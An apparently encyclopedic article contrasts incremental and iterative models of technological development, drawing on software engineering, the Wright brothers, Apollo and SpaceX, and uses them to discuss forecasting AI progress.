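# Incremental and Iterative Models of Technological Development and Their Use in Forecasting AI

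## What incremental and iterative development mean

Incremental and iterative development are two ways of making something complicated over a long time. In incremental development, builders finish one part at a time and join the parts as they go. In iterative development, they make a rough version of the whole thing, try it out, and remake it until it is good enough. The terms come from software engineering, where managers use them to plan projects that last months or a few years. People who study or forecast technology can borrow them to ask whether an entire technology, such as aeroplanes or solar panels, came together from separately finished parts or through improvements to a bad early version. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters who count the abilities that AI still lacks assume incremental progress, while those who extend the rate at which existing systems improve assume iterative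 progress.

### Adding and redoing

In *Using Both Incremental and Iterative Development* (2008), Alistair Cockburn, a software consultant and co-author of the 2001 Agile Manifesto for software development, treats both as ways of scheduling work. A team that develops incrementally builds the parts of a system at different times or rates and integrates each part when it is finished, rather than building everything and joining it all at the end. A team that develops iteratively sets time aside to revise and improve what it has already built, rather than planning to get everything right the first time.

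Since each strategy has its own opposite, Cockburn writes that "neither strategy presupposes, requires, or implies the other". A project can use both, either or neither. A team that uses neither builds all the parts, joins them at the end and leaves no time for changes.

He illustrates the other possibilities with projects he knew. Project Laddie incremented but barely iterated. Every two weeks the team finished a few more features, and a customer who spotted a mistake had to choose between delaying new features and sending the correction to the back of the queue. The customer complained that he had to get everything right the first time. Project Baker, with 200 people, had the opposite problem. Its managers told everyone that requirements and designs could change at any time, so programmers wrote code for designs that their colleagues had already altered, and the testers never received pieces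 that fitted together. Project Winifred both incremented and iterated. About 45 people at its peak delivered working software every three months for 18 months, and within each three-month period every team showed real users its unfinished work at least twice. These are a consultant's recollections, picked to teach a lesson, so they are poor evidence about which strategy works best, but they do show that real projects combine incrementing and iterating in different ways.

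Cockburn finds increments much easier to plan than rework. A manager divides the system into useful slices, and the team builds them one after another. No one can reliably predict which parts will need rework, how many times, or for how long. As a first guess, he suggests allowing a third of the original development time for the first revision and half of that for the second. Work that took six weeks would then need two weeks for the first revision and one for the second, nine in all. He tells managers to replace these fractions with their own numbers.

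### The *Mona Lisa*, twice

In the best-known illustration of the difference between incremental and iterative development, Leonardo paints the *Mona Lisa* as if he were developing software. O'Reilly's *Agile experience design* credits the idea to John Armitage, and the consultant Jeff Patton used it in *Don't know what I want, but I know how to get it* to distinguish the two terms. If Leonardo works incrementally, he finishes one patch of the canvas completely before starting on the patch beside it, so the whole figure isn't visible until the last patch is done. If he works iteratively, he sketches the entire figure, adds rough shapes and colours, and keeps reworking the whole picture until it is good enough or he runs out of time.

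Cockburn retells the story with a patron in it. Leonardo shows him a sketch, and the patron objects that the woman must look left, not right. The change is easy because Leonardo has only made a sketch. With about a third of the money spent, the patron complains that the head is too big for the body, and Leonardo fixes that too. At the final viewing the patron would still prefer bigger eyes, but he pays. If Leonardo had finished the painting one patch at a time, he would have had to scrape off an expensive, finished eye to make her look left.

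Patton likens pure incrementing to painting by numbers, which works only because an artist has already made the picture, drawn the outlines and numbered the areas. In an earlier column, *The Neglected Practice of Iteration*, Patton observes that people build neighbourhoods one complete house at a time, but nobody builds a house by painting and furnishing the first room before starting on the second. The same construction work can therefore look incremental at one scale and not at another.

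Black Swan Farming, a consultancy's site, argues that the *Mona Lisa* picture may set up a straw man, because it implies that anyone who works incrementally must have a fully formed idea of the result before starting. The objection seems right for products whose parts are useful alone, such as a town, which can add houses for centuries without anybody knowing its final shape. It seems weaker for a portrait, or for any machine whose parts have to fit one another. In practice most builders combine incremental and iterative work, and It's a Delivery Thing, a blog on software delivery, adds a third *Mona Lisa* sequence in which the painter does both.

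### Where the practice came from

Engineers used incremental and iterative methods long before anyone debated the terms. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) traces the practice to the 1930s, when Walter Shewhart, a quality expert at Bell Labs, proposed improving products through short cycles of planning, doing, studying and acting. In the 1950s the builders of the X-15, a hypersonic aircraft, applied the same approach to hardware. Some of them moved on to NASA's Project Mercury, whose programmers worked in half-day cycles, and some Mercury staff later helped start a division of IBM that wrote software for the US military.

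That division used the method on large projects. In 1972 it built the command and control system for the first US Trident submarine, more than a million lines of code, in four rounds of about six months each, and faced a $100,000 penalty for each day of delay. Its rival TRW began a missile-defence system the same year. The first version tracked a single object, and the engineers refined each of the four later versions using what they had learned from the one before. The space shuttle's main flight software took 17 rounds over 31 months because the requirements kept changing during development. In most of these projects the engineers added functions and revised old ones in the same round, which helps explain why later writers had trouble distinguishing the two ideas.

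They were avoiding the "waterfall", a single pass from requirements to design to code to testing. Many people trace it to a 1970 article by Winston Royce, but as Larman and Basili point out, Royce advised teams facing a new kind of program to build it twice and deliver the second version, which is iteration in Cockburn's sense. A 30-month project might spend ten months on a pilot.

Larman and Basili write as advocates, and their history is mostly a list of successes. They cite a review in which three-quarters of a $37 billion sample of US defence projects failed or went unused, but they give no failure rate for comparable iterative projects. Their article establishes that iterative development is old and that very large projects have succeeded with it, but not how often it fails.

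### The same words with other meanings

Software writers contradict each other on what these terms mean. Scrum Inc., a firm associated with the Scrum method of running projects in short rounds, agrees with Patton's idea but says he uses the wrong word for it. Patton calls development iterative when the whole comes gradually into focus. According to Scrum Inc., the programmers Harlan Mills and Fred Brooks had long called this *incremental*. Mills and Brooks wanted programmers to grow software like a plant, so that it works at every stage.

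The disagreement extends well beyond one firm. Larman and Basili note that some people use "iterative" only for rework, while in agile methods it also covers forward progress. They date this broader usage to at least 1968. InformIT's *Software Development* finds "no widespread agreement on usage" of "incremental development". SEBoK's *Incremental Life Cycle Model*, part of a reference guide for systems engineers, lists incremental building as one kind of iterative model. The Lateral Lens, a newsletter, found that three people who co-wrote the Agile Manifesto define iterating differently. Cockburn defines it as revising. Ron Jeffries defines it as repeating the working cycle and adding an increment each time, so by his definition every team that works in rounds is both iterative and incremental, whether or not it revisits anything. Martin Fowler defines it as completing all the activities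 for one feature before moving to another.

In innovation studies, which examines how firms and industries change, "incremental" has another meaning. It describes a small improvement and is the opposite of "radical". Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, classify a new product by whether it reinforces or overturns the core concepts behind the old one and whether it changes how the components link together. An incremental innovation reinforces the concepts and leaves the linkages unchanged, while a radical innovation overturns the concepts and changes the linkages. Adding a wholly new part to a machine usually changes the linkages, so an increment in Cockburn's sense can easily fall outside this definition of incremental innovation.

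Iterative work is also sometimes called incremental. In *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, Norman and Verganti compare product design to climbing a hill, where higher ground means a better product, and they associate climbing step by step with incremental innovation. But a designer who climbs by repeatedly testing and changing a product is iterating, by both Cockburn's definition and Patton's. Their sense of the terms is the useful one for studying how a technology grew, because it separates adding parts from remaking existing ones. The small-improvement sense should go by its full name, *incremental innovation*, to avoid confusion.

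### From projects to technologies

Applying "incremental" and "iterative" to a whole technology extends what these writers meant, though some of them do look beyond software. *Software Development* describes iteration as a way to build "software (or anything)", and Endler, Yokell and Roedler, in *Development Approach Concepts*, discuss incremental and evolutionary approaches for engineered systems in general. They add that every real project involves some iteration and that the boundaries between approaches are not clear-cut. Still, all of these writers have in mind a project with a plan, people in charge and a customer who can say what is wrong. Flight was developed by rival inventors in different countries, with nobody managing the whole effort or giving them a list of parts to build.

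Cockburn uses "incremental" and "iterative" for choices that a manager makes in advance. Applied to a technology, the words describe a pattern that an observer finds in its history or expects in its future. In the *incremental model*, a technology develops as people add parts or capabilities to what exists. In the *iterative model*, it develops as people rework a whole that already exists in crude form. This meaning of "iterative" is closer to Patton's sketch than to Cockburn's definition, which also includes small local repairs, such as a musician re-recording a few bars of a finished track. One round of building, testing and revising is a *cycle*, and its length is the *cycle time*.

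A practical test is to ask whether anyone at the time had a complete version that did the job badly. The answer can still depend on scale, as it does with houses and neighbourhoods. An engineer who fits a better engine to an aeroplane has replaced one part, but a historian of aviation may count the change as another reworking of the whole aeroplane. The label alone is therefore of little use to a forecaster, who also has to say which parts are missing, or what counts as a cycle and how much each cycle improves the technology.

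### A worked example

Suppose that a machine needs five parts, and that separate groups of engineers will have them ready in years 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20. The machine does nothing until all five are in place. The year in which it starts to work is then the latest of the five dates:

T = max(3, 5, 8, 12, 20) = 20

In year 12 the builders have four of the five parts, but the machine won't work until the fifth arrives in year 20. Finishing the first four parts faster would not make it work any sooner. If the fifth part arrived in year 10 instead, the machine would work in year 12, because the part due that year would then be the last to arrive.

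A forecaster who uses the incremental model therefore needs a complete list of the missing parts and a good estimate for the slowest of them. Omitting a necessary part can only move the forecast earlier, and including an unnecessary one can only move it later. Cockburn's remark that increments are easy to estimate doesn't apply here, because his managers drew up the list of parts themselves, while a forecaster of an unbuilt technology has to guess it.

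Uncertainty about dates also accumulates across parts. If each of five parts independently has a 90% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all five are ready is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. With ten parts it is about 35%. If one discovery would supply several parts at once, the chances are not independent and these figures are too low. If engineers cannot begin one part until they have finished another, the forecaster must add their times together instead of taking the latest of several parallel dates.

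Now suppose that somebody has already built a crude version of the whole machine. It will be worth having once it is ten times better, and each cycle improves it by 20%. The gains compound, so after *n* cycles the machine is 1.2ⁿ times as good as at the start. After 12 cycles it is 8.9 times as good, and after 13 it is 10.7 times as good, so the builders need 13 cycles. More generally, if *g* is the gain per cycle, *M* the required improvement and *c* the cycle time, then

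n = ln M / ln(1 + g), rounded up to a whole number, and T = n × c

How long 13 cycles take depends entirely on *c*. The waits for a tenfold improvement look like this:

| Gain per cycle | Cycles needed | One-month cycles | One-year cycles | Two-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 2.1 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 20% | 13 | 1.1 years | 13 years | 26 years |
| 30% | 9 | 9 months | 9 years | 18 years |

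To forecast iterative development, a forecaster needs the gain per cycle, the cycle time, and some measure of how far the crude machine is from being good enough, rather than a list of parts. The forecaster has to choose what counts as good enough, because iteration has no natural end. Learning Guild's *Buzzword Decoder* observes that developers can always make one more version, whereas an incremental product is done when its pieces are together. A mistake about this target changes the forecast relatively little. If the machine had to be twenty times better instead of ten, the builders would need 17 cycles instead of 13. A mistake about cycle time matters more, because doubling the cycle time doubles the wait.

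The gain probably depends on the cycle time. A team that revises its machine every month will tend to change less each time than one that spends two years on a redesign, so it would be a mistake to shorten the cycle in a forecast and leave the gain at 20%.

A steady 20% is also a generous assumption. In *Incremental Radical Innovation*, a reply to Norman and Verganti, Langrish (2014) borrows the idea of a local maximum from evolutionary biology. A climber who takes only small upward steps eventually gets stuck at the top of the hill he started on, even if a higher hill stands nearby, because every small step from there leads down. Suppose that the first cycle brings a 20% gain and every later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so 18%, then 16.2%. The machine then levels off at about 6.7 times its original quality and never becomes ten times better, however many cycles its builders run.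 After three cycles it is 1.65 times as good as at the start, compared with 1.73 times under constant gains, and a forecaster with rough measurements could easily miss the difference.

### Smooth and sudden progress

Incremental development can make a technology useful suddenly or gradually, although in everyday speech "incremental" suggests slow, steady progress. The builders of the five-part machine add parts for twenty years, but the machine is useless until the last year, when it becomes fully useful. A neighbourhood is also built incrementally, but its usefulness grows smoothly because each house can shelter people as soon as it is finished.

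Iteration can also produce either curve. If the quality of the crude machine rises 20% with every cycle, an observer who measures quality sees regular progress, while one who tracks only whether customers will buy it sees nothing until the 13th cycle, when the machine passes the tenfold mark and a market suddenly appears. The shape of the curve therefore depends as much on what the observer measures as on how the builders work. Researchers can measure the size of a *discontinuity*, an advance well above the past trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. They have to look at the work itself to find out whether the builders added a last part or remade the whole.

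## Powered flight: repeated redesign of a crude machine

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, built three gliders and then three powered machines between 1900 and 1905. All six could carry a person, and the brothers tried to correct the faults of each machine in the next. Powered flight therefore fits the iterative model fairly well, with a cycle time of about a year. The fit is imperfect because the brothers added one large part, the engine, halfway through, and because they depended on existing parts and measurements from other people.

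### Three gliders

The brothers took up flying after Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, died in a crash in 1896. In a 1901 talk included in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. He thought this lack of practice was the main reason nobody had solved the problem. The brothers therefore planned a glider that a steady wind would hold up like a kite, so that they could practise by the hour.

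The Wrights also wanted a better way to balance. Lilienthal kept his glider level by shifting his body, but Wright and Wright (1908) point out in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* that the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings, while the pilot's weight stays the same. Their pilot instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other.

The Wright brothers took their first glider to Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, in 1900. Twisting the wings worked, but the machine needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour to carry a man, and they got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had hoped for. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, from 165 to 308 square feet, and curved the wings more deeply. The new machine glided more than 300 feet, but it had only about a third of the lift they had calculated. It also sometimes turned the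 wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle slowed down and dropped. A fixed fin at the back made this worse. They eventually solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings.

The missing lift led them to doubt the published figures. Engineers of the time calculated lift, in pounds, as

L = k × V² × A × C

where *V* is the speed of the wind in miles an hour and *A* is the wing area in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface facing it, and *C* is the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing gets at a given angle. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, and Lilienthal's table gave a *C* of 0.545 at three degrees. In a 17-mile wind the 1901 glider should then have lifted 243 pounds, almost exactly what it weighed with a pilot aboard. In fact that wind would not hold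 up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds, at three degrees.

According to NASA, the brothers later settled on a coefficient closer to 0.0033, which cuts the predicted lift to 160 pounds. Wilbur also found that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high. Because lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting that error lowers the prediction to about 121 pounds. He blamed the rest of the shortfall on Lilienthal's table and on a loss of lift from stacking one wing above the other.

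In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers stopped relying on other people's data and tested small model wings in a wind tunnel, at angles from zero to 45 degrees. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models, while the brothers remembered nearly fifty. They doubted one odd result, in which a square plate seemed to get more pressure from the wind at 30 degrees than at 45. To check it, they made a weather vane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the measurement was right, the vane would settle with one plate at about 30 degrees to the wind and the other at about 50, instead of pointing straight into the wind, and it did. By mid-December they had found that Lilienthal's table was largely correct after all and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong.

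The tunnel let the Wrights run many short cycles on the wing between the yearly cycles of the whole machine. They then built the 1902 glider from their own data, and it worked. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, several over 600 feet and some against a 36-mile-per-hour wind. They flew the same glider again in the autumn of 1903 and stayed up for as long as 70 seconds.

### Adding the engine

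The Wright brothers asked car and engine makers for a motor that gave eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most replied that they were too busy, so the brothers designed one themselves. Their machinist, Charles Taylor, had a test version running six weeks after they started the design. The finished engine gave 12 horsepower after running for a minute.

The propellers gave the Wright brothers more trouble. They had hoped to borrow the theory from marine engineers, but after a century of building ship propellers, the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers argued for months before they understood the problem well enough to design propellers by calculation. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

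Wilbur made the first attempt on 14 December 1903, from a hillside. The machine climbed too steeply, stalled, and came down after three and a half seconds. Three days later, on level ground and into a wind of over 20 miles an hour, the brothers made four flights totaling less than 100 seconds. Orville's first lasted 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet. The next two were slightly longer, and on the last Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds. The front rudder tended to swing too far each way, so the machine kept rising suddenly and darting back towards the ground. After the fourth flight, a gust rolled the machine over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

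### From one minute to half an hour

The 1904 machine was heavier and stronger but otherwise similar, and at first it did worse. When the brothers invited the Dayton newspapers to watch at a field outside the city, the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. The next day it flew 60 feet. The brothers made more than 100 starts that year, and on 9 November they flew almost four circles, covering three miles in just over five minutes.

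When the Wright brothers began flying in circles, they found a fault that could not have shown up in 1903, when they flew only in straight lines. In a turn, the machine would sometimes tip over sideways whatever the pilot did. During one flight in 1905 it headed for a thorn tree, hit it with the left wing and flew on. They did not fully cure the fault until the end of September 1905, and on 4 October they flew 20 miles.

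| Machine | Best results in the brothers' accounts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 glider | About two minutes of gliding in all | Too little lift |
| 1901 glider | Over 300 feet | A third of the calculated lift; turned the wrong way |
| 1902 glider | Over 600 feet; 70 seconds in 1903 | No engine |
| 1903 Flyer | 852 feet in 59 seconds | Pitched up and down |
| 1904 machine | 3 miles in 5 minutes 4 seconds | Tipped over in turns |
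| 1905 machine | 20 miles in 33 minutes 17 seconds | Carried only one person, lying down |

Between December 1903 and October 1905, the duration of the longest flight increased 34-fold over two rebuilds. That is nearly sixfold per cycle, far above the 20% gain in the worked example. Speed barely changed, from a little over 30 miles an hour through the air in 1903 to an average of 36 in 1905. Flights lasted longer mostly because the brothers fixed faults that had ended earlier ones, and the machine itself changed much less than the duration did. A forecaster who tracked speed would have seen little progress in the two years when the aeroplane became practical.

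### Langley's Aerodrome

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had better funding than the Wrights and a far better engine. The War Department gave him $50,000. His assistant Charles Manly designed an engine that produced 52 horsepower and weighed 124 pounds, according to *Manned Flight Attempts*. It weighed about 2.4 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 17 for the Wrights' engine if theirs met its 200-pound limit.

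Langley had also been through many cycles, but with unmanned models, which he scaled up to build his full-size Aerodrome. In Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn't Have the Right Stuff*, the historian Peter Jakab says Langley did not grasp how quickly the loads on a structure grow with its size. An exact copy four times as long has 16 times the wing area and 64 times the weight. The Wrights had run into the same problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and the bigger ones flew worse.

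Langley's quarter-size model flew in August 1903. On 7 October his crew catapulted the full-size machine off a houseboat with Manly aboard, and it fell straight into the Potomac. The *New York Times* called it a "Flying Machine Fiasco", as WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012) recounts. The second launch was on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The back wings folded up and the machine dropped into the river almost upside down, and Manly had to swim out from under the wreckage, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*.

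Manly had never practised in a glider version of the Aerodrome. The Wrights complained of experimenters "mounting delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage", and the complaint fits Langley, although neither launch lasted long enough to test Manly's flying. According to Monash University's account, a snag in the launching mechanism caused the first failure, so the wings may not have been at fault both times. A full-size glider would still have been a much cheaper way to test their strength. Langley tested the whole machine with a pilot only twice, while the Wrights made about a thousand piloted trials in the autumn of 1902 alone.

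### What the Wrights did not have to redo

The engine is the clearest example of how the Wrights relied on other people's work. They built their own, but others had already invented the petrol engine and made it light. Introducing Wilbur's 1901 talk, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the Chicago engineer Octave Chanute said that builders had reduced petrol engines to between 12½ and 15 pounds per horsepower. Wilbur thought a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would be enough, and he knew of several builders who had already made motors with half that weight per horsepower.

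The brothers also took the frame of two stacked wings from earlier experimenters, after Chanute and others had improved it. They wrote that their reading had let them avoid many hopeless approaches. Even the faulty tables helped, and the brothers' own tests mostly vindicated Lilienthal. Fifty years earlier, they could perhaps have gone through the same cycles of gliding, but they would have had no suitable engine to add at the end.

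### Forecasts before the first flight

In his 1901 talk, Wilbur used the incremental model to make an explicit forecast. He said that flight needed wings, power and balance, and that people had already solved the first two "to a certain extent". An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in 1893 and crashed because its crew could not balance or steer it. He predicted that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved balance, because "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

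He was right about the most important missing part but underestimated how much work remained. Within months the brothers had to make new measurements of wings, and then work out how propellers behave. Balance also turned out to be more than one problem, since they could balance a glider in 1902 but could not reliably balance an aeroplane in a turn until 1905.

A short list of missing parts did not make Wilbur optimistic. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes him admitting in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. Chanute was more hopeful but still cautious. In 1901 he expected that "for some limited purposes at least, man will eventually be able to fly". In October 1903, on the day of Langley's first launch, he wrote to Wilbur that he hoped the brothers would next turn a full circle in a glider before trying anything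 more ambitious. They flew with an engine ten weeks later and did not turn a circle until the following year.

The public was more pessimistic. The brothers recalled that by 1900 people put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion machines. Business Jet Traveler also quotes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial estimating that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one million and ten million years to produce a machine that really flew.

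Wilbur did have a reason to expect a long wait. In 1901 he argued that ships and land vehicles could start out feeble and improve. A boat that does 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still do four miles an hour with one horsepower, but a flying machine that does 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower needs at least 500 to stay up. On this argument, nobody could build a crude early aeroplane and then improve it. The brothers got round the difficulty by using gliders, which need no engine but present the same problems of lift and balance.

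The iterative model would have been much more useful to forecasters from late 1902 onwards than in 1901. By late 1902, anybody who knew that the brothers' glides had roughly doubled in length in a year, and that suitable engines existed, could reasonably have expected a powered flight within a year or two. In 1901 there had been only two cycles, both with disappointing lift, and the man who knew most about them despaired.

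Outsiders had less evidence. They had heard about the inventor Hiram Maxim, who gave up after spending $100,000, about a failed machine funded by the French government, and about Langley. These projects had put very few full-size machines into the air, so they provided little evidence of how fast somebody could improve one by flying it hundreds of times, though it was natural to read them as signs that flight was very far off.

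### Did the brothers know a secret?

In September 2021, several researchers debated in writing how suddenly AI might become powerful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that flying would become an industry as aircraft improved. He also thought that so few people had been working on the early machines because they had little value.

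Rob Bensinger, a colleague of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to summarize Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say the Wrights knew a secret, meaning important information that most people lack and that gives its owner an edge. He read Christiano as saying that plenty of people could see that something like an aeroplane was possible, and that the Wrights were unusual only in caring about it for reasons other than money. Christiano replied that the brothers probably knew "a bit of stuff", but that making something valuable generally takes a lot of stuff. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but denied that they must always require huge sums of money or follow earlier machines that could do much the same job.

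The Wright brothers had three things their rivals lacked: better data on wings, a theory of propellers and, above all, a way to control the machine in a turn. In January 1908 the French pilot Henri Farman won a prize for a circular flight of just over one kilometre, more than three years after the Wrights had circled for three miles. French pilots were still afraid to tilt their machines in a turn, according to Historic Wings (2016), and tried to skid round with the wings level. The pilot Léon Delagrange said "Nous sommes battus" ("We are beaten") when they saw a Wright machine bank steeply in 1908.

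Lack of interest cannot fully explain that lead, because Maxim and two governments had spent a good deal on flight before the Wrights succeeded. But much of what the brothers knew came from years of building and gliding, not from the one decisive idea that "secret" suggests. They had also made some of it public, describing the twisting of the wings in Wilbur's 1901 talk and the details of the rudder in a patent, yet their rivals still took years to catch up.

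The evidence supports Christiano's account of the money. The brothers began flying as a sport and did not expect to recover what they spent. Their 1903 machine had no practical use. Even in 1905, when they could fly for half an hour, they had no buyer. In a January 1908 letter to Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright complained that the real difficulty was convincing armies that an aeroplane could be practical at all. The US government eventually contracted for a machine that could carry two men and enough fuel for 125 miles.

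But the aeroplane's impact did not simply grow as the machine improved, although Christiano's account would suggest that it should. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* relates that the brothers had a practical aeroplane in October 1905 and then stopped flying until 1908. They were partly to blame for the lack of buyers. Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute in October 1905 that they had never intended to show the machine before agreeing on a sale. They asked the French government for one million francs, payable only after a 50-kilometre demonstration flight. By 1908 several other inventors, most of them French, had flyable aircraft too.

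Each side is right about a different question. Two people with a small budget gained a lead of about three years over better-funded rivals, largely because of what they had learned. That lead brought them little money or power while it lasted, because the aeroplane was not yet worth much and the few possible customers doubted it. Flight therefore shows that a small group can gain a large technical lead, but it is not an example of one suddenly producing something of enormous value.

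Bensinger doubted that forecasters can learn much about AI from cases like this. He argued that the power of a new kind of machine depends on how it works, not on how useful other inventions were when they first appeared. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought it sensible to start from the rate at which past technologies had made sudden jumps, and to depart from it only after learning something specific about the new technology. Even on Shah's approach, the Wright Flyer is only one case, and a forecaster would need many more to estimate the rate.

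## Spaceflight: adding capabilities and rebuilding rockets

The Wright brothers started with gliders that could already carry a person, but nobody had a crude version of a Moon landing to improve. When President John F. Kennedy proposed a landing to Congress in May 1961, Americans' only experience of spaceflight was a single 15-minute trip that didn't reach orbit. NASA landed people on the Moon eight years later, largely by adding one capability at a time, as the incremental model describes. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, has worked more iteratively, flying whole rockets, often losing them, and rebuilding.

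### From orbit to the Moon

NASA's Mercury capsules carried one person. John Glenn circled the Earth three times in one in February 1962, and Gordon Cooper stayed up for 34 hours in May 1963. NASA then used the two-person Gemini capsules to develop more of the skills needed for a Moon trip. Ed White spent about 20 minutes outside his capsule in June 1965. That December, two Gemini capsules met in orbit and flew within a foot of each other, and the crew of one stayed up for two weeks. In March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking, with an uncrewed target vehicle. A stuck thruster then set their capsule spinning, and they had to come home early.

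This list of skills depended on a decision NASA made only in July 1962. Its engineers had considered sending one large craft straight to the lunar surface and back, which would have required no rendezvous in space. They chose instead to leave the main craft orbiting the Moon while a small lander went down and returned to it. This saved a great deal of weight but made rendezvous and docking indispensable. A forecaster who listed the missing skills in 1961 could easily have got the list wrong, because NASA had not yet decided which skills it would need.

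Adding a skill sometimes took several attempts. White's spacewalk in 1965 had looked easy, but Gene Cernan overheated on his in June 1966, his visor fogged up, and he had to give up his main task. The next two spacewalkers also struggled. For the last Gemini flight, in November 1966, Buzz Aldrin practised underwater and NASA fitted the craft with extra handholds and foot restraints. He then worked outside without serious trouble. It had taken NASA more than a year to get from its first spacewalk to useful work outside the craft.

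NASA planned Apollo as a sequence of lettered mission types, each meant to test something the earlier ones had not.

| Mission type | What it added | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The complete Saturn V rocket, without a crew | Apollo 4, November 1967; Apollo 6, April 1968 |
| B | The lander in Earth orbit, without a crew | Apollo 5, January 1968 |
| C | A crew in the main craft, in Earth orbit | Apollo 7, October 1968 |
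| C-prime | A crew in lunar orbit, without a lander | Apollo 8, December 1968 |
| D | A crew in the lander, in Earth orbit | Apollo 9, March 1969 |
| E | Main craft and lander together in a high Earth orbit | None |
| F | A full rehearsal in lunar orbit | Apollo 10, May 1969 |
| G | The landing | Apollo 11, July 1969 |

NASA added C-prime to the original plan because the lander was running late in the summer of 1968. The mission sent the main craft around the Moon without a lander, and NASA later dropped mission E. Like the slowest part in the five-part machine described earlier, the lander set the earliest possible date for a landing, but managers could test other things while they waited. Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing itself, taking its lander down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The later H and J missions added precise landings, longer stays and a rover.

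The sequence also leaves out major rework. In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed three astronauts, including Ed White. NASA redesigned the capsule, including its hatch and the air inside it on the pad, and did not fly a crew until 21 months after the fire.

### Testing the Saturn V whole

Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama had planned to flight-test Apollo's Saturn V rocket one stage at a time, as it had done with an earlier Saturn rocket. The first stage would fly with dummy stages on top, and later flights would add a live second stage and then a live third. In the autumn of 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered the team to make the first flight with every stage live and a spacecraft on top. Two of his officials had just told him that, under the existing plan, NASA had about one chance in ten of landing on the Moon before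 1970.

Testing three stages in sequence takes at least three flights, each with its own rocket and months of preparation. If each stage has an independent 90% chance of working, a first flight that tests all three together has about a 73% chance of success. Mueller accepted a larger chance of losing an expensive rocket in exchange for possibly saving two flights.

Apollo 4 reached orbit on that first attempt. Apollo 6 shook badly, two of its second-stage engines shut down early, and its third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults, and the third Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon. Von Braun, who had doubted the order, later wrote that people could not have landed on the Moon as early as 1969 without it.

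NASA added capabilities in sequence but tested its largest rocket as a whole, so the rocket's flight tests did not follow the incremental pattern. This was less risky than it looks, because NASA had fired every stage on the ground and had already flown the third stage on a smaller rocket. The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N1, complete from the start, but never fired the whole first stage on the ground. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972. Two rockets are a small sample, but they suggest that engineers can skip intermediate flights more safely if they have already done the intermediate tests on the ground or on another rocket.

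### Landing the Falcon 9

SpaceX had to learn to reach orbit before it could focus on bringing rockets back. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times for three different reasons before succeeding on its fourth launch, in September 2008. Foust (2026) notes in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that another failure could have put the company out of business.

The larger Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first launch, in 2010. SpaceX hoped to recover the first stage, or booster, by parachute, but the booster broke up in the atmosphere on the first two flights. From 2013 the company tried restarting the engines to slow the booster, first over open water. In January 2015 it aimed for a floating platform. The steering fins ran out of hydraulic fluid just before touchdown, and the booster smashed into the deck. SpaceX gave the next booster more fluid. In April a valve that controlled the engine's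 thrust responded too slowly, and the booster toppled over after landing.

A Falcon 9 then disintegrated on its way to orbit in June because a strut had failed in its upper stage. On the next flight, in December 2015, the booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral. Landings at sea failed in January 2016, when a leg did not lock, and in March, before one succeeded in April. SpaceX launched a used booster for the first time in March 2017.

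SpaceX could afford so many failures because customers had already paid for the rockets. They wanted their satellites or cargo in orbit, and most had no stake in what happened to the booster afterwards. Every launch therefore gave the engineers a nearly free attempt with a machine they would otherwise have thrown away, an advantage few inventors have. Even so, the company stopped short of full reuse. Falcon 9 still throws away its upper stage on every flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion foils unprecedented maneuver* (2026).

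### Fifteen flights of Starship

Starship, which SpaceX intends to replace Falcon 9, has a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. Between December 2020 and March 2021 it destroyed four prototype ships in short flights within the atmosphere, and a fifth landed safely in May 2021. The full rocket has made these test flights:

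| Flight | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | Engines failed; SpaceX blew up the tumbling rocket |
| 2 | November 2023 | The stages separated, then both exploded |
| 3 | March 2024 | The ship nearly reached orbital speed, then broke up on re-entry |
| 4 | June 2024 | Both stages came down gently in the sea |
| 5 | October 2024 | First booster catch |
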